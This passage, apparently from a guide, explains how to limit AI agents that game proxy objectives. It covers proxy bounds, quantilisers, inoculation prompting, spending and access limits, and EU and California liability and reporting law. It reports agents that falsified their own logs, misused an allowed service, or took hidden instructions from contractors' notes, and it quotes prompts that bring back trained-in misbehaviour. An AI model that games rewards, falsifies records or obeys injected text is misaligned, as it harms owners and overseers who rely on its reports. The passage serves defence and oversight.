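An owner can penalise the agent for departing from behaviour that is already acceptable, such as the way experienced staff do the job, instead of listing what to avoid. This can help because a proxy is usually most reliable for ordinary behaviour. Average speed, for instance, is a fair guide to commuting times until cars park on the ramp.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward while the trusted policy is in charge. Let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the agent's improvement over that policy on each reward, measured in standard deviations. Then

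$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\right),$$

where $D$ measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved. To calculate it, take each combination of situation and action, divide how often it occurs under the agent by how often it occurs under the trusted policy, average this ratio over the agent's own behaviour, and subtract 1. $D$ is 0 if the two behave identically, and 1 if the things the agent does are on average twice as common as before.

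Suppose $r$ is 0.6. A cautious agent with $D = 1$ improves the proxy by 0.9, and the formula guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.17. A bolder agent with $D = 4$ improves the proxy by 1.5, but its guaranteed minimum true improvement is −0.17, so it may have made the true outcome worse.

The guarantee holds only if the agent never does anything that the trusted policy would never do. The designer also has to know $r$, which means measuring the true objective for at least a sample of ordinary behaviour, and the housing association would have to visit flats to do that.

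Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on several simulations, including three that Pan's group had used. The table shows the true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Kept close in its actions | Kept close in situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
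| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |

The glucose results show why it isn't enough to compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than usual each time stays close to the trusted policy at every dose, but over many doses the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Developers of language models commonly penalise a model when its choice of words departs from the trusted policy's, which works well for single answers. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to work less well for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, where small changes can add up.

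These figures somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit, because the researchers report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that easily would train on it instead. Keeping an agent close to a trusted policy also limits how much it can improve. In the epidemic simulation, an agent trained on the true reward reached −2.65, far better than any agent that had to stay close. Staying close also preserves the trusted policy's faults. The robot arm that learned to open the wrong drawer had sometimes opened it before that training.

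### Choosing at random from the better options

A *quantiliser* is a simpler way to limit how hard an agent searches. It ranks the actions that a trusted policy might take by their proxy score, then picks at random from the best fraction $q$, such as the top tenth when $q = 0.1$. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) summarises it.

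The attraction is a limit on harm that doesn't require anyone to know which actions are harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the reason. If the trusted policy takes action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantiliser takes it with a probability $Q(a)$ of at most $D(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm the action does, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

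If a trusted clerk causes a serious accident in 1 decision out of 10,000, the quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ causes one in at most 1 decision out of 1,000. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will cause the accident every time if that action leads to it.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The trusted policy really is that safe. If the clerk's accident rate is 1 in 100, the quantiliser's could be 1 in 10.
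- Harm is never negative, so no hidden benefit of one action can cancel the hidden harm of another. Carey shows that if the unmeasured part of the objective can be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation of the trusted policy has a guarantee.
- It covers one choice. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps in a row, and the clerk takes each with a chance of 1 in 100. The clerk's chance of all three is one in a million. An agent that quantilises each step separately could take each with a chance of 1 in 10, and all three with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The multiplier has grown from 10 to 1,000.

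The agent could avoid the last problem by choosing among complete plans, but then someone needs a trusted source of them. The owner also has to pick $q$, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open how to choose an acceptable level of risk or estimate the expected error.

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated games with deliberately poor proxies. One game rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, and a conventional agent learned to lean over and fall. The quantilisers beat the conventional agent in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. An owner with good records of human work should therefore try an agent that copies the staff before building anything more elaborate.

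### Stopping learned cheating from spreading

Developers can't remove every loophole from training, and a model that learns to cheat there may go on to misbehave elsewhere. *Inoculation prompting* allows some cheating but tries to change what the model learns from it. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. One such instruction, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), includes the words "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". A model that cheats after reading this is following instructions, so training should be less likely to teach it to cheat against people's wishes.

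*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid's group reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, and that Anthropic has started using the method to train its Claude models. MacDiarmid's group measured the effect in realistic reinforcement learning, but tested the models without the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a similar prompt were present.

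Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model behaved well on unrelated questions when it had no system prompt (the standing instruction that frames a conversation). It gave many more harmful answers under several harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not have this effect on the original model.

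In another test, some training examples gave answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation later gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the examples' format. Inoculated models almost never did, but when the researchers restored the training prompt, nearly all the answers named Hitler. In some models, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the answer back.

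These experiments trained models to imitate fixed examples, which is a harsher test than the training MacDiarmid's group used. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, as it would in reinforcement learning, the share of harmful answers under the original prompt fell from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. Dubiński and colleagues saw no harmful answers under similar or opposite prompts. Written reasoning in the training data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1. Inoculation therefore seems worth using, but passing a test without the prompt doesn't show that a model has lost the behaviour.

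More training on good examples has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful conversation. It gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary test questions, but to 22.3 percent when instructed to format its answers as computer code.

A developer who knows the training prompts can search for the instructions that bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers produce internal activity similar to that of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts them better than similar wording does. A business that buys an agent can't inspect its internal activity, but it can test the agent under the exact instructions and formats it will use, and repeat the test when they change.

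### Limiting what the agent can do

Since none of these methods guarantees a sound objective, an owner also needs limits that hold whatever the agent is pursuing. The simplest is a cap on total spending. If an agent can spend \$200 per action and take 50 actions between reviews, its owner could lose \$10,000 before anyone looks. Capping the agent's total spending between reviews at \$1,000 limits the loss to that amount, however many actions it takes. The bank or payment company should enforce the cap, because an agent can ignore one that exists only in its instructions.

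A cap on spending limits only the harms that cost the owner money at the time:

| Harm | Does a spending cap limit it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds that nobody is owed | Yes | The cap itself |
| Bills sent to strangers | No, because sending them is almost free | A limit on new recipients and on the total billed |
| Prices that rise with a rival's | No, because they bring money in | A price ceiling and a comparison with unaffected products |
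| A leak of customers' records | No | No access to records the job doesn't require |
| An injury from a machine | No | Physical limits on speed, force or area |

The agent that billed fifty strangers had only \$300 to spend, but its invoices came to thousands of dollars.

An agent's access to other systems needs its own limit. The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next blocked certain commands but otherwise left internet access open. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a stricter policy for training, which blocks all outside connections except to services on an approved list. An approved list is safer against tricks that nobody has thought of, because connections the developers overlooked stay blocked. Agents can still misuse the services on the list, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they built their message board on an internal service they were allowed to use.

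A person should approve any step that can't be undone, such as deleting records, signing a contract or publishing something, before the agent takes it. The approver needs to see the evidence, not just the agent's summary of it. For a boiler repair, that might be the tenant's own message. Approval also works only when there are few requests. A clerk who gets 400 a day and gives each one a minute will spend nearly seven hours on them, and will probably soon stop reading. It is better to let the agent take small, reversible steps without approval, even if it makes some mistakes, and save the clerk's attention for the rest.

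An owner can raise the limits in stages as evidence accumulates. If an agent handles 300 refunds under supervision without a bad one, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of tests). At 1,000 refunds a day, that would mean ten bad refunds, or \$2,000 if each is worth \$200. An owner who can't accept that loss should either supervise more cases or move to 100 refunds a day first. The calculation assumes that the next stage will resemble the last one, so the owner should move the agent back a stage when there is a new type of customer or a new product.

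Logs should be read-only to the agent, or preferably out of its reach entirely, since the agents in OpenAI's July test falsified parts of their own records. The owner also needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, by cancelling its passwords and payment cards, and then any orders, emails or transfers it has already scheduled. Someone should rehearse this before release and have the authority to do it without a meeting.

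### Who pays and who must report

When limits fail, the loss often falls on somebody who never agreed to deal with the agent. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product, is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technical proof would be excessively difficult.

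A misgeneralised objective could count as a defect, because a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A business that substantially modifies a product can also take on the manufacturer's liability, and this could include a business that retrains an agent it bought.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A tenant who fell ill in a freezing flat might have a claim against the agent's developer. A shopper who paid too much because two pricing agents had stopped competing would have to rely on competition law instead. Claims against the business that used the agent mostly depend on each country's ordinary law of contract and negligence.

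Duties to report incidents are separate, and narrower than many people expect. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay, and providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to do so normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027.

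California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. But losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or \$1 billion of damage. An agent could break into a company and copy its data without meeting either condition for reporting.

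Most businesses that use agents therefore have no general duty under these laws to report an agent that gamed its objective, and their suppliers may have none either. A buyer can fill part of this gap with a contract that requires the supplier to report similar faults at other customers within a few days, keep the records an investigator would need, and pay for losses that the agent's training caused.

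### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy that suits one cause can be useless against another that looks the same from outside. If the housing association's agent has closed a job while the boiler is still cold, the investigation should decide what happens next:

| Diagnosed cause | What to change | What would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | Give credit only when the tenant confirms the repair, then ask someone to cheat the new rule | More training on the old reward, which would teach the trick more thoroughly |
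| Misgeneralised objective | Train on visits that fixed nothing, and test on new ones | Rewriting the reward, which already scored those visits correctly |
| Mistaken belief | Correct the record and check it against a second source, such as a temperature reading | A penalty for early closing, since the agent thought the job was done |
| Ambiguous instruction | Say what counts as finished | Retraining, when a sentence would do |
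| Outside manipulation | Stop text in contractors' notes from acting as an instruction, and limit what the agent can do after reading it | A better measure of repairs, which the hidden instruction would bypass |
| An owner who wanted it | Give the decision to a regulator, or to somebody who answers to the tenants | Any technical correction that the managers are free to switch off |

If the agent learned to cheat while its developer was training it, only the developer can retrain the model to correct that. The association can ask whether the developer used inoculation or monitoring, and can test the agent under the association's own instructions.

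Investigation and retraining can take months, and tenants need working boilers in the meantime. The association can start by letting the agent schedule jobs but not close them. A clerk who phones 30 tenants a day to ask whether their heating works would prevent this harm under any of the first five causes, even before anyone knows which one is responsible.
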